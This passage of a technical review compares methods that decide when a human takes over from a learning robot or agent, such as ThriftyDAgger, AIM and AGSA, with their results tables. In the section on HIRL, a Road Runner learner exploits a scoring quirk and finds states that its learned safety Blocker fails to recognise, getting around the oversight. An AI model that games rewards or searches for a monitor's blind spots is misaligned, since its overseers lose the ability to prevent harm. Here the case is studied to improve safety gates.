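In three simulated movement tasks, with a trained policy as the supervisor, LazyDAgger reduced switches by 79%, 56% and 46% compared with SafeDAgger. LazyDAgger's interventions are longer, so whether it also reduces the burden depends on *L*. Its burden was lower at any value of *L* in one task, but only when *L* was above 4.3 and 7.6 actions in the other two. SafeDAgger may therefore be the better choice when *L* is near zero, as it is when the expert is a program.

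In a physical test, a two-armed robot had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. A person supplied the corrections, and the policies did not learn during the test. In ten attempts each, behaviour cloning without help never succeeded, SafeDAgger succeeded twice and LazyDAgger succeeded eight times. LazyDAgger switched control 21 times in total and used 43 human actions, compared with 53 switches and 34 actions for SafeDAgger. By the formula above, LazyDAgger is less of a burden if a switch counts for more than about 0.28 of an action.

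Both of LazyDAgger's unsuccessful attempts were failures that its gate missed, and SafeDAgger's gate missed three. The two gates use the same test to start a takeover, so a better rule for handing control back cannot prevent this kind of error.

### ThriftyDAgger's novelty and risk tests

Later in 2021, much of the same group addressed the takeover test in *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021). They argue that a gate should call for help in unfamiliar states and also in familiar ones where the learner is likely to fail. They use a robot gripper to illustrate the problem with relying on disagreement. The gripper can safely move differently from the expert in open space, but not while closing on an object.

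ThriftyDAgger measures novelty with an ensemble of five networks. It calculates the variance of each component of the action, such as movement along one axis, across the networks, then averages these variances.

For risk, it trains another network to estimate *Q*, the chance that the learner will reach the goal from the current state if it takes its proposed action and then carries on by itself:

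risk = 1 − *Q*

This network learns from recorded steps taken by both the person and the learner. For a step that reaches the goal, the target is 1. For any other step, the target is 0.9999 times the network's estimate for the next state, using the action the learner would take there. If that estimate is 0.6, the target is also about 0.6, and the risk is about 0.4. Repeated training carries information about success back from the goal to earlier states. The factor of 0.9999 slightly lowers the estimate for states further from the goal, by about 1% over 100 steps.

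A learned risk estimate can be badly wrong in states unlike those it was trained on. The novelty test gives some protection because it triggers a takeover in unfamiliar states regardless of the risk estimate. The estimate also does not have to be exact, as long as it separates risky states from the rest.

The rules for switching are:

- The person takes over if novelty is above its threshold or risk is above its threshold.
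- The learner gets control back if its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below a second, lower threshold.

The handback rule compares the learner's action with the person's, as in LazyDAgger, instead of using the ensemble variance. Agreement between the two suggests that the state is familiar enough to trust the risk estimate, and a low estimate suggests that the learner can finish the task from there.

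The engineer chooses an intervention budget, which is the share of time steps at which the robot may call for help, and the method calculates the thresholds from states the learner has visited. With a budget of 1%, the takeover thresholds for novelty and risk are the values that only 1% of those states exceed. For handback, the risk threshold is the median risk across those states, and the limit on the difference between actions is the average difference in states where the person was in control. The method updates the takeover thresholds after each episode.

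This makes the number of calls easier to predict, but it does not tie the thresholds to a fixed level of safety. Every learner has a riskiest 1% of states, however good it is, so a poor learner may need help much more often than the budget allows, while a good one may call for help it does not need. Each test also gets the full budget, so the total can reach twice the chosen rate if the two tests flag different states.

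### ThriftyDAgger's original results

The main simulated task was to pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder. Hoque and colleagues started each learner with 30 human demonstrations and then ran 10,000 training steps with each gate. ThriftyDAgger's budget was 1%. They tested the trained policies 100 times without help and 20 times with a person available.

| Method | Takeovers in training | Training steps under human control | Success without help | Success with help |
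|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | None | None | 24% | Not tested |
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24% | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48% | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57% | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty test only | 87 | 936 | 49% | 18 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk test only | 60 | 2,555 | 49% | 12 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73% | 20 of 20 |

Removing either test lowered the rate of success without help from 73% to 49%, which supports using both. ThriftyDAgger also beat HG-DAgger, which Hoque and colleagues take as evidence that the interventions it requested were at least as informative as those chosen by a person who knew the task.

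ThriftyDAgger's learner also had more human data, which weakens this conclusion. ThriftyDAgger's 1% budget limits how often the robot calls the person, but not how long each takeover lasts. The robot stayed within the budget, making only 84 calls in 10,000 steps, but takeovers lasted about 49 steps on average, compared with about 14 for HG-DAgger. As a result, the person was in control for 42% of training. Including the initial demonstrations, ThriftyDAgger's learner had 6,840 human actions to learn from and HG-DAgger's had 4,392. Some of the improvement may come from this extra data rather than better timing.

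The physical task is a fairer comparison because ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger used similar amounts of human control. A surgical robot had to route a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, using only camera images. The learners started with 25 demonstrations and trained for another 1,500 steps. Both methods succeeded every time when a person was available to help. Without help, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts, HG-DAgger in 10 and behaviour cloning in none. The difference between ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger is too small to show that either gate is better.

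Hoque and colleagues also ran a study in which ten participants each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. With the automatic gates, participants played a card-matching game until a robot signaled for help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and had no game. Each session lasted 350 time steps.

| Gate | Tasks completed | Interventions | Human actions | Card pairs found |
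|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 |

These are averages per participant. ThriftyDAgger's robots completed 80% more tasks than those using the next best gate, and participants found 58% more card pairs, even though they performed fewer actions. Participants reported less frustration and mental load with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two gates.

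In all these tasks, the robot can wait. In the ring simulation, time stopped during a takeover until the person pressed a key, and LazyDAgger explicitly assumes that the task can pause. A gate for a moving car would have to alert the person several seconds before a failure. Neither paper measured how long before a failure its warnings came.

### Policies with more than one good plan

Ensembles can also disagree when every proposed action is safe. In the steering example, three networks propose to pass the parked car on the left and two on the right. Either route is safe, but the variance of 34.6 would trigger a takeover. Executing the average of 1.2 degrees would also be wrong, because EnsembleDAgger would then steer almost straight into the parked car. Menda and colleagues ruled out such cases by assuming that the expert mostly acts in one way in a given state.

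Many newer robot policies can learn several ways of doing a task. A diffusion policy generates a sequence of actions by starting with random numbers and removing noise in small steps. To train one, engineers add a known amount of noise to a recorded action sequence, and the network learns to predict that noise or a closely related quantity. The prediction error is called the denoising loss.

Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, use the same loss as a gate:

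1. The policy generates an action sequence for the current view.
2. The gate adds different amounts of random noise to many copies of the sequence, 512 in their experiments, and calculates the average denoising loss.
3. It compares this loss with the losses on the training data. In most tasks, a state counts as unfamiliar if its loss is higher than 99% of them.
4. The expert takes over if this happens several times in a row, usually twice, so that a brief fluctuation does not trigger a call.

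If the demonstrations include passing on both sides, plans to go left and plans to go right both have a low loss. The gate therefore needs only one policy and does not treat a situation with several valid plans as unfamiliar. It has no test for returning control to the policy, because the expert always finishes the task after taking over.

To measure how well each gate predicted failure, Lee and colleagues trained policies that succeeded about half the time and ran 100 simulated episodes per task without help. They recorded whether the gate would have called for the expert. In the table, the first number is the share of failing episodes in which the gate did not call for the expert, and the second is the share of successful episodes in which it did.

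| Task | Diff-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 12% / 23% | 19% / 69% | 5% / 79% |
| Pushing an object, one expert | 17% / 8% | 0% / 89% | 0% / 98% |
| Pushing an object, two experts | 0% / 48% | 71% / 10% | 42% / 34% |
| Plugging in a charger | 32% / 18% | 78% / 73% | 74% / 69% |

The two-expert task most resembles the parked-car case, because one expert preferred to turn the object clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Surprisingly, the ensemble had few false alarms there but missed most of the failures. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the variance already in the training data. If the gate sets its threshold from data full of disagreements like the parked-car one, the threshold could rise above 11.6, and the gate would then treat the unfamiliar junction as normal.

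Lee and colleagues report accuracies of 37% for EnsembleDAgger and 21% for ThriftyDAgger on the charger task. Accuracy has to lie between the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. That range would be 22% to 27% for EnsembleDAgger and 26% to 31% for ThriftyDAgger, so at least some of these numbers must be wrong.

The older gates were also at a disadvantage because Lee and colleagues rebuilt them around diffusion policies, whose action sequences can drift apart over time even when they start out alike. The results show that ensemble variance transfers poorly to these policies, but they do not overturn ThriftyDAgger's results with simpler networks. *Reward-DAgger* later tested both ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger against its own gate.

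In one recorded attempt, a charger slipped in the robot's grip and Diff-DAgger triggered a call for help at 9.1 seconds. In the corresponding ThriftyDAgger attempt, the robot kept trying to plug the charger in, and the gate triggered a call only after the robot dropped it, at 14.7 seconds. The ensemble gate never triggered a call, and the attempt timed out at 25 seconds.

In every simulated task, policies trained with Diff-DAgger succeeded more often than those trained with the other gates on the same number of expert demonstrations. With camera input, for example, its policy plugged in the charger 84% of the time, compared with 47% for ThriftyDAgger and 37% for EnsembleDAgger. Each round was also much faster because Diff-DAgger trains one network instead of five.

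Denoising loss still measures familiarity, and it is a poor guide to whether a familiar plan will work. A plan that resembles the demonstrations but doesn't account for the hidden kerb could also have a low loss.

### Comparing whole chunks of action with the demonstrations

A policy that plans in chunks predicts a short sequence of future actions at once. This makes its movements smoother, but it can also hide a failure. If the robot fails to grip an object, it may still move to the target location without it. *AutoIntervene* describes a gate for such policies that compares the camera view and the planned actions with the demonstrations.

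The system stores the camera views from every moment of the training data, each with the 40 actions that followed. During a task, it looks for stored views that resemble the current one. The robot has three cameras, and each match gets the score of its worst-matching camera, so a good match from above cannot make up for a poor one at the wrist. Among the best visual matches, the system picks the three whose actions are closest to the robot's plan. It uses these to compute one score for how similar the views are and another for how far the planned actions are from the stored ones. It calculates the action score separately for each arm and uses the worse one.

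While the policy acts, the system searches only the current and later parts of the demonstrations, because the same view can require different actions at different stages. While a person acts, it searches the whole memory, since they may have moved the task to another stage.

The thresholds come from six successful demonstrations that the policy did not train on. A plan is suspect if either its visual score or its action score is among the worst 5% in those demonstrations. The person takes over after two suspect results in a row. The policy regains control when both scores stay out of the worst 30% twice in a row. As in LazyDAgger, regaining control is harder than keeping it. However, *AutoIntervene* compares the policy's plan with past demonstrations rather than with the person's current action.

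This difference mattered in a test where the robot had to open the lid of a box. The experimenters moved the box 5 centimetres in ten attempts so that the robot would miss, and left it alone in ten others. *AutoIntervene* requested help in all ten disturbed attempts, returned control correctly every time and never interrupted an undisturbed attempt. LazyDAgger's gate detected only four of the ten failures and interrupted eight of the undisturbed attempts. It never returned control, because the person's recovery movements remained too different from the learner's proposals. RND-DAgger, which uses the same novelty threshold to give the person control and to return it to the robot, detected eight failures but made many unnecessary switches.

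The test covers one task and one kind of disturbance, and the experimenters had to adapt the other gates to a policy those gates were not designed for. Broader support comes from seven real tasks in which a two-armed robot handled objects such as towels and boxes. After two rounds of training, policies trained with *AutoIntervene* succeeded 80% of the time on average, compared with 69% for policies trained with a person deciding when to switch. They also did better than policies trained on extra full demonstrations.

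The gate needed both scores. Without the visual score, it missed every failure caused by moving the box, because the planned actions still looked normal. Without the action score, it still caught nine out of ten, but only 56% of the handbacks that should have followed happened correctly.

Both scores miss some failures. In another test, the experimenters lowered an object slightly, so that it looked much the same on camera but the robot's grip missed. The robot kept repeating the same failed grasp, and each attempt resembled a successful one. *AutoIntervene* moved its search forward through the demonstrations as the robot acted, and the gate called for help if the robot was still trying to grasp the object after the search had reached the end. This caught the failure in all ten trials, compared with only three in ten without the forward movement.

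## Gates trained to copy human interventions

An engineer can record when a person steps in and train a classifier to make the same decisions, instead of choosing a warning signal such as disagreement or novelty. The person's judgement then defines what counts as dangerous, so nobody has to write a formula for it.

### HIRL and the Blocker

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, built a gate of this kind for video games. Their method is HIRL, short for human intervention reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the learner has no expert to imitate. It tries actions and adjusts its policy to increase a numerical reward, such as a game score, so it normally finds out that an action is disastrous by trying it. HIRL puts a person between the learner and the game:

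1. The learner proposes an action, and the person checks it before the game executes anything.
2. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the learner receives a penalty instead of the usual reward.
3. The system records the state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
4. After about 4.5 hours, supervised learning fits a classifier, called the Blocker, to these records.
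5. The Blocker replaces the person and oversees the learner permanently.

Each block is a takeover that lasts a single step. The learner never imitates the substituted action, and learns only from the penalty.

Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the overseer would not accept it under any circumstances, even at the start of training. An overseer could tolerate a car that drives slowly while it learns, but not one that hits a pedestrian. Atari games contain nothing this serious, so the researchers chose an outcome to forbid in each of three games. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases a bird, the bird must not die on the first level.

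Changing the action at the last moment can prevent all of these outcomes. It may not prevent the loss of a point in Pong, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past. The researchers left out such cases, which made the job easier for the person, who needed no skill at the game, and for the Blocker, which only had to recognise immediate danger.

The Blocker outputs a score for each proposed action and blocks those above a threshold. A missed catastrophe matters far more than a false alarm, so the procedure starts with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raises it until the learner can make progress. After blocking an action, the Blocker always moved the paddle up in Pong, removed the shot from the learner's action in Space Invaders, and made the learner choose again in Road Runner.

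Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell 50-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but at that rate a learner would still die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

The Pong experiments also show why the Blocker is never removed. In a comparison run, the learner was penalised for catastrophic actions but nothing blocked them. Its catastrophe rate fell, then levelled off above zero. Neural networks can forget old lessons as they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Even after the learner had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. When Saunders and colleagues stopped the learning and made the policy always take its most probable action, it no longer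 attempted any catastrophes. A long record of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a gate can be removed while the policy is still learning.

### How the learner got past the Blocker

The first Blocker for Road Runner worked well for most of the training run, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of a learner with no oversight.

The cause was a quirk in the scoring. A bird that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it can earn more points than on the harder second level. Reinforcement learners often discover this exploit. The Blocker stopped the usual method, but the learner eventually found another, which was to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker presumably failed because this position looked unlike its training examples.

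Saunders and colleagues compare the learner's exploration to a random search for inputs that fool the Blocker. The learner can find such inputs without seeking them, because random variations that the Blocker wrongly allows earn a reward, and training makes them more frequent. Testing the Blocker on a held-out set of the person's decisions reveals little of this problem, because the set covers only the early learner's behaviour.

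The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labelling mistakes in the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker. The retrained Blocker reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001, so some of the original's weakness had come from the human labels.

In Pong, one Blocker worked with every learner tested, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The forbidden states in Pong all look similar, so an adversarial learner has few unusual ones to find. The risk of a learner getting past the gate depends on both how varied the catastrophes are and how hard the learner searches.

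Blocking can also leave gaps in the gate's training data. In Space Invaders, the person stopped the learner from shooting the left-hand barrier, so it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. It then rarely went under the other two barriers, so the record contained almost no examples of shots at them. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting enough examples would take 70 hours. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right of the screen, which is easy in a game but may be impossible with a physical robot.

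### The cost of the person's time

The Blocker needs examples of catastrophic actions, and the person has to watch everything that happens between them. Saunders and colleagues estimate the cost like this:

person's time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the learner attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts. The total human time is therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours. Attempts were this frequent because the learner was still untrained. Once it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations.

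| Case | Time per label | Observations per catastrophe | Catastrophes needed | Person's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained learner | 0.8 s | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
| Learner that already avoids most catastrophes | 0.8 s | 100,000 | 120 | About 110 days |
| The same learner with the fastest possible labelling | 0.1 s | 100,000 | 120 | About 14 days |

Teaching the Blocker one simple rule would take 110 days of round-the-clock watching, or about 330 working days with eight-hour shifts. Even at 0.1 seconds (last row), which the researchers treat as the limit of human speed, it would take two weeks of continuous watching.

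The formula implies that a Blocker takes more human time to train when the learner starts out safer, perhaps because it trained in a similar environment, or when danger is hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms, a learner might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from, and watching that many frames would take a person at least a year.

Saunders and colleagues suggest several remedies. The learner could look for catastrophes early, under supervision, so that the person sees more of them per hour. The person could take breaks while the learner is in familiar territory, but the program that calls them back must never miss a new danger. The learner could also build a model of its environment and use it to predict catastrophes without attempting them.

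In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tested the last of these ideas in two small grid worlds. A neural network first learned to predict the result of each move. A planner then used its predictions to choose actions while a person blocked dangerous ones for up to 1,000 steps, after which a Blocker took over the blocking. At 0.8 seconds per label, labeling 1,000 steps would take about 13 minutes.

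In the grid world where the agent must stay out of the water, this system entered a catastrophic state 22 times during training, compared with 157 times for an ordinary reinforcement learner with a Blocker and 188 times for one without. The Blockers in the first two systems were trained on 1,000 steps and were not yet fully accurate.

In Prakash and colleagues' experiments, a Blocker trained on the planner's data caught an average of 98% of dangerous actions across four sizes of training set, while one trained on an ordinary learner's data caught 98.5%. These results do not support their claim that the planner-trained Blocker catches more on average. It did raise fewer false alarms. After 1,000 steps, 81% of its blocks were justified, compared with 70% for the other. Fewer false alarms make learning faster but do not make the gate more reliable, and results from such small worlds are weak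 evidence of what training would require in a game like Montezuma's Revenge.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, extend the Blocker to catastrophes that a last-moment change cannot prevent. Their system uses a learned model of the environment to simulate several steps ahead, and an ensemble of Blockers estimates the danger at each step. If the highest estimate exceeds a threshold, a planner immediately replaces the learner's action. In one of their test tasks, a puck must avoid a barrier. The task has two versions with different puck accelerations, and in one the puck cannot avoid the barrier by reacting only at the last moment.

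A system whose Blocker looks ahead using a learned model reportedly had fewer catastrophes than HIRL in simulated control tasks. It also explored differently and received a penalty that grew as it approached danger, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of looking ahead. The method helps with catastrophes that develop slowly, but it adds another source of error because the Blocker relies on the learned model's predictions.

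### AIM

Cai and colleagues' Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) avoids most of the labelling work, because a person has to decide when to intervene only during a short warm-up. AIM uses the expert's actions to estimate how likely a person would be to step in. The learner copies the expert through imitation learning, so it needs no reward.

A neural network called the proxy value function takes a state and an action and outputs a number, *Q*. A high *Q* means that an expert would probably intervene. Two loss terms train it. The first uses states in which the expert has acted:

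label loss = average of [*Q*(expert's action) + 1]² + average of [*Q*(learner's action) − 1]²

The second average includes only states where the squared difference between the expert's action and the learner's is greater than a limit, ε. The loss pushes *Q* towards −1 for the expert's action and towards +1 for a learner's action that is far from it. Suppose ε is 0.04 and the expert steers at 0.4. If the learner proposes 0.1, the squared difference is 0.09, so training pushes *Q* for that proposal towards +1. If it proposes 0.3, the squared difference is 0.01, so the proposal gets no label.

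The second term spreads these values to states in which the expert has never acted:

consistency loss = average of [*Q*(this step) − 0.99 × highest *Q* at the next step]²

If the highest value at the next step is 1, the target for this step is 0.99, and ten steps before the problem it is about 0.90. The gate can therefore trigger a call for help before the learner's action is clearly wrong. The published formula uses the highest value over all possible next actions, whereas ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate uses the action the learner would take. Most states allow some action that would need correcting, so the formula's estimates should lean towards caution.

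A takeover begins when *Q* for the learner's proposed action exceeds a threshold. AIM sets this threshold so that *Q* exceeds it in only 5% of the states in the learner's own record, and updates it during training. A general upward bias in *Q* does little harm because the threshold rises too. The expert then stays in control until the squared difference between the expert's action and the learner's is no more than ε. AIM sets ε to the average squared difference across the states the expert handled in the warm-up, which lasts two episodes in the experiments.

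Cai and colleagues argue that requests for help decline automatically as the learner improves, because fewer of its actions differ enough from the expert's to be labeled +1. But the threshold falls along with the values, so the share of recorded states above it stays fixed, as with ThriftyDAgger's budget. A decline would have to come from new states being easier than the recorded ones, or from shorter takeovers. Requests did decline in a simple driving test, where AIM requested help only near traffic cones and a roadblock after 2,000 training steps and made no requests after 4,000, while ThriftyDAgger was still requesting help near the obstacles.

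### What AIM's experiments measured

The main experiments used MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic, and a MiniGrid task in which the learner finds its way through a series of doors while seeing only its immediate surroundings. Each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the expert's time. The success rates are for the trained learner acting alone. PVP is another human-gated method.

| Method | MetaDrive: expert actions | MetaDrive: all steps | MetaDrive: success | MiniGrid: expert actions | MiniGrid: all steps | MiniGrid: success |
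|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 2,000 | 2,000 | 33% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1% |
| HG-DAgger | 900 | 2,000 | 61% | 200 | 2,000 | 20% |
| PVP | 400 | 2,000 | 62% | 200 | 2,000 | 34% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% | 2,000 | 5,600 | 38% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% | 2,000 | 7,400 | 42% |
| AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% | 400 | 4,400 | 63% |
| The expert itself | – | – | 84% | – | – | 78% |

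Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no experiments with people. In MetaDrive, the expert was a policy trained for 20 million steps. It also provided the "human" interventions in the warm-up, stepping in whenever its action differed enough from the learner's. Their case against ensemble variance calls for the same caution, because the expert they call human in their example was also a policy. It intervened when the car ahead turned suddenly, although the variance was low.

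According to the abstract, AIM improves on ThriftyDAgger by 40% in "human take-over cost and learning efficiency". The closest match in the results is the MetaDrive success rate, where AIM's 82% is 41% higher than ThriftyDAgger's 58%. AIM used only 5% fewer expert actions and 19% fewer total steps in that task. In MiniGrid, it used 80% fewer expert actions and succeeded 50% more often. AIM's advantage is large in both tasks, but the 40% figure is not the reduction in takeovers in either.

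The comparison with human-gated methods depends on how one counts effort. For HG-DAgger and PVP, every step counts towards the 2,000 because someone has to watch it, whereas for AIM only the expert's own steps count. This is reasonable if watching is the main burden, but it gave AIM twice as many expert actions as HG-DAgger in MetaDrive and nearly four times as many steps in the simulator. In a fairer test of timing, new policies were trained from scratch on equal amounts of data from AIM and PVP. The two sets of policies did about equally well, which suggests that AIM's requests were about as informative as interventions made under constant supervision.

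Both loss terms improve performance. Removing the consistency loss lowered the success rate in MetaDrive from 82% to 57%, so looking ahead accounts for much of the improvement.

AIM's "would intervene" label, like SafeDAgger's, measures the distance between two actions, not whether anyone judged an intervention necessary. It therefore shares SafeDAgger's weakness of treating harmless and dangerous differences alike. AIM copies an expert with a fixed tolerance for disagreement, and no one has tested whether such an expert resembles a human supervisor.

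### Recorded decisions from people using software agents

Recordings of real interventions are easier to collect when the agent works in a web browser. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each completed 20 web tasks with an agent's help. The 400 sessions contain 2,748 steps by the agent and 1,476 by the participants, and show when each person paused or overrode the agent.

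People often intervened for reasons unrelated to danger. Some asked for toothpaste without naming a brand and realised they had a preference only when the agent chose the wrong one. Others took over because a menu was too complicated for the agent. They also differed in style. Some rarely intervened, some stepped in late and finished the task themselves, some kept trading control with the agent, and some made brief corrections and handed control back. A gate that copies their average behaviour may not suit any of them.

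Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict whether a user would intervene, given the page, the history and the agent's next action. They excluded users who rarely intervened. The trained models predicted interventions 61 to 63% better than untrained models, and users rated an agent with this gate 36.8% more useful. These results support training gates on recorded decisions, but they measure convenience more than safety.

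One of their measures, the Perfect Timing Score, shows the difference:

score = σ(*hit* − 0.2 × sum of squared distances of early calls) ÷ σ(1)

Here *hit* is 1 if the model calls at exactly the right step and 0 otherwise, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model that never calls scores 0.68, while one that calls only once, two steps early, scores 0.42. That ranking may suit a shopping assistant, whose unnecessary questions are annoying. For a car the ranking should be reversed, because a warning two steps early is much better than none.

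*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a guard for software agents in which a fine-tuned language model decides whether to execute each proposed action, ask the user or refuse. HIRL's Blocker can only allow or block an action, so it decides cases near its threshold without human review. An option to ask sends such cases to a person, but the training data must then show when to ask. *SAFETY SENTRY* identifies producing those labels as the hard part.

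### AGSA

A gate trained to copy human interventions also copies their faults. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan, ICLR 2025) argues that people make poor real-time supervisors because they get tired, they may not know the task, and a slow network can delay their commands. In one simulated drive, a gate trained this way requested human help at a safe moment, probably because people had been overcautious near hazards.

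Their method, AGSA, short for Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy, asks people to judge interventions after the gate has requested them. The gate is a separate agent that learns by reinforcement which of two choices has the higher long-term value, calling the person or leaving the learner in control. Each call goes like this:

1. The gate requests help, and the person says whether the state really needed it.
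2. The person controls the system for a fixed number of steps, four in most of the experiments.
3. The person says whether this stretch of control went better or worse than their previous one, or about the same.
4. The learner resumes.

The person's comparisons train a second network, which gives each step a preference reward so that stretches the person prefers have higher totals. If two stretches total 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the person will prefer the first is e² ÷ (e² + e¹), or about 73%. When the gate calls for a takeover, its reward is the person's verdict on the call (1 or 0) plus 0.03 times the total preference reward during the takeover.

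The learner receives a reward of −1 for the step just before each takeover and 0 for its other steps. It does not imitate the person, so it does not learn to copy a clumsy takeover. The person's actions still matter because they determine where the learner resumes.

Giving verdicts afterwards removes the time pressure, but the person judges only the calls the gate made. If the gate makes no call before a crash, the person gives no verdict. The gate's estimate of the value of not calling then depends on the preference reward for the learner's own actions, and Xue and colleagues report that this reward generalises poorly to those actions. An unnecessary call gets a verdict of 0 rather than a penalty. The design therefore gives clearer feedback about false alarms than about missed failures, and only weakly discourages false alarms.

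The paper includes a guarantee that the combination of person and learner performs at least as well as the better of the two, minus a term for errors in the preference reward:

combined performance ≥ better performance − 2ε ÷ (1 − γ)²

Here, ε is the largest error for any state and action, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. With the paper's γ of 0.99, the subtracted term is 20,000ε. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the guarantee is uninformative unless ε is below 0.005. The support for AGSA therefore comes from its experiments.

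In three simulated walking and running tasks, trained policies of low, medium and high skill played the part of the person. Replacing AGSA's gate with one that copied interventions, while training the learner in the same way, gave these average scores, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level:

| Task | AGSA's gate | Gate that copies interventions | Ensemble gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 94 | 90 | 81 |
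| Walker2d | 118 | 6 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah | 87 | 77 | 22 |

The copied gate was nearly as good in Hopper and useless in Walker2d. In these tests, programs with access to the true task reward, rather than people, produced the verdicts and comparisons. The results therefore show how AGSA performs with accurate feedback, but they do not test its assumption that people can provide such feedback.

A trial in MetaDrive used real people, all students who were new to the simulator. Xue and colleagues added random delays and changes of speed to make control harder. Every method in the table trained for 20,000 steps. RLIF is a human-gated method that also penalises the learner for the step before a takeover. The safety cost rises with each collision or departure from the road.

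| Method | Steps with human involvement | Safety cost in training | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 20,000 | 64 | 17% |
| RLIF | 20,000 | 63 | 19% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 17,300 | 55 | 0% |
| Gate that copies interventions | 9,400 | 66 | 0% |
| AGSA | 7,900 | 51 | 40% |

AGSA needed the least human involvement and produced the best learner, although that learner's 40% success rate is poor for a driver. Its learner had a higher safety cost per test episode than RLIF's (5.8 against 3.9), perhaps partly because a car that gets further has more chances to hit something. On a five-point scale, participants rated the concentration they needed at 1.6 for AGSA, 2.0 for the copied gate and over 4 for both human-gated methods.

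EnsembleDAgger succeeded 60% of the time in AIM's MetaDrive tests and never in AGSA's. The two groups set up the simulator and the training differently, so the quality of the expert may not explain the whole gap. The gap is still a reason to doubt that AIM would keep its 82% success rate if the expert were a nervous student using a delayed keyboard instead of a trained policy.

The count of human involvement covers watching and driving, so it may leave out the time people spend on verdicts and comparisons. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) argues more generally that takeovers can become rarer while total oversight grows, because people spend more time labelling outcomes, checking the gate and recalibrating it. HIRL's 4.4 hours likewise exclude the 20 minutes of relabelling and the work of finding out that the Blocker had failed.

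*UniIntervene++* (2026) automates more of the intervention process by training an intervention agent alongside the policy it supervises. The agent learns to decide when to take over, choose the corrective action and return control. A person can still override both the agent and the policy as a last resort, but only if they are watching when both go wrong.

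## Setting a gate's threshold and measuring its errors

A gate's threshold determines how strong a warning must be to trigger a takeover. ThriftyDAgger derives its thresholds from an intervention budget, and LazyDAgger uses two thresholds to reduce rapid switching of control, but neither method sets thresholds by comparing the harm of a failure with the burden of a takeover.

### When a takeover is worth its cost

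A takeover costs something, such as the expert's time, and it may come too late to prevent the failure. To keep the expected total cost as low as possible, a gate should call for a takeover when

probability of failure × loss from a failure × chance of rescue > cost of the takeover

A takeover is worthwhile when the loss it prevents on average is greater than the loss it causes. Suppose a failure is a loss of 100, a takeover is a loss of 2, and the expert rescues the situation 90% of the time. The threshold on the learner's probability of failure is then 2 ÷ (100 × 0.9), or about 2.2%, so the gate should call the expert even when the learner would succeed 97 times out of 100. If a failure is a loss of 10,000, the threshold drops to about 0.02%. This is why HIRL's Blocker, which must miss almost no catastrophes, has to start with a very low threshold.

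A late alarm makes rescue less likely, which raises the threshold even though the situation is no safer. If the expert can rescue only 30% of situations by the time the alarm sounds, the threshold rises to 6.7%. At a 1% chance of rescue, a takeover isn't worthwhile even when failure is certain, because it saves 1 on average and costs 2.

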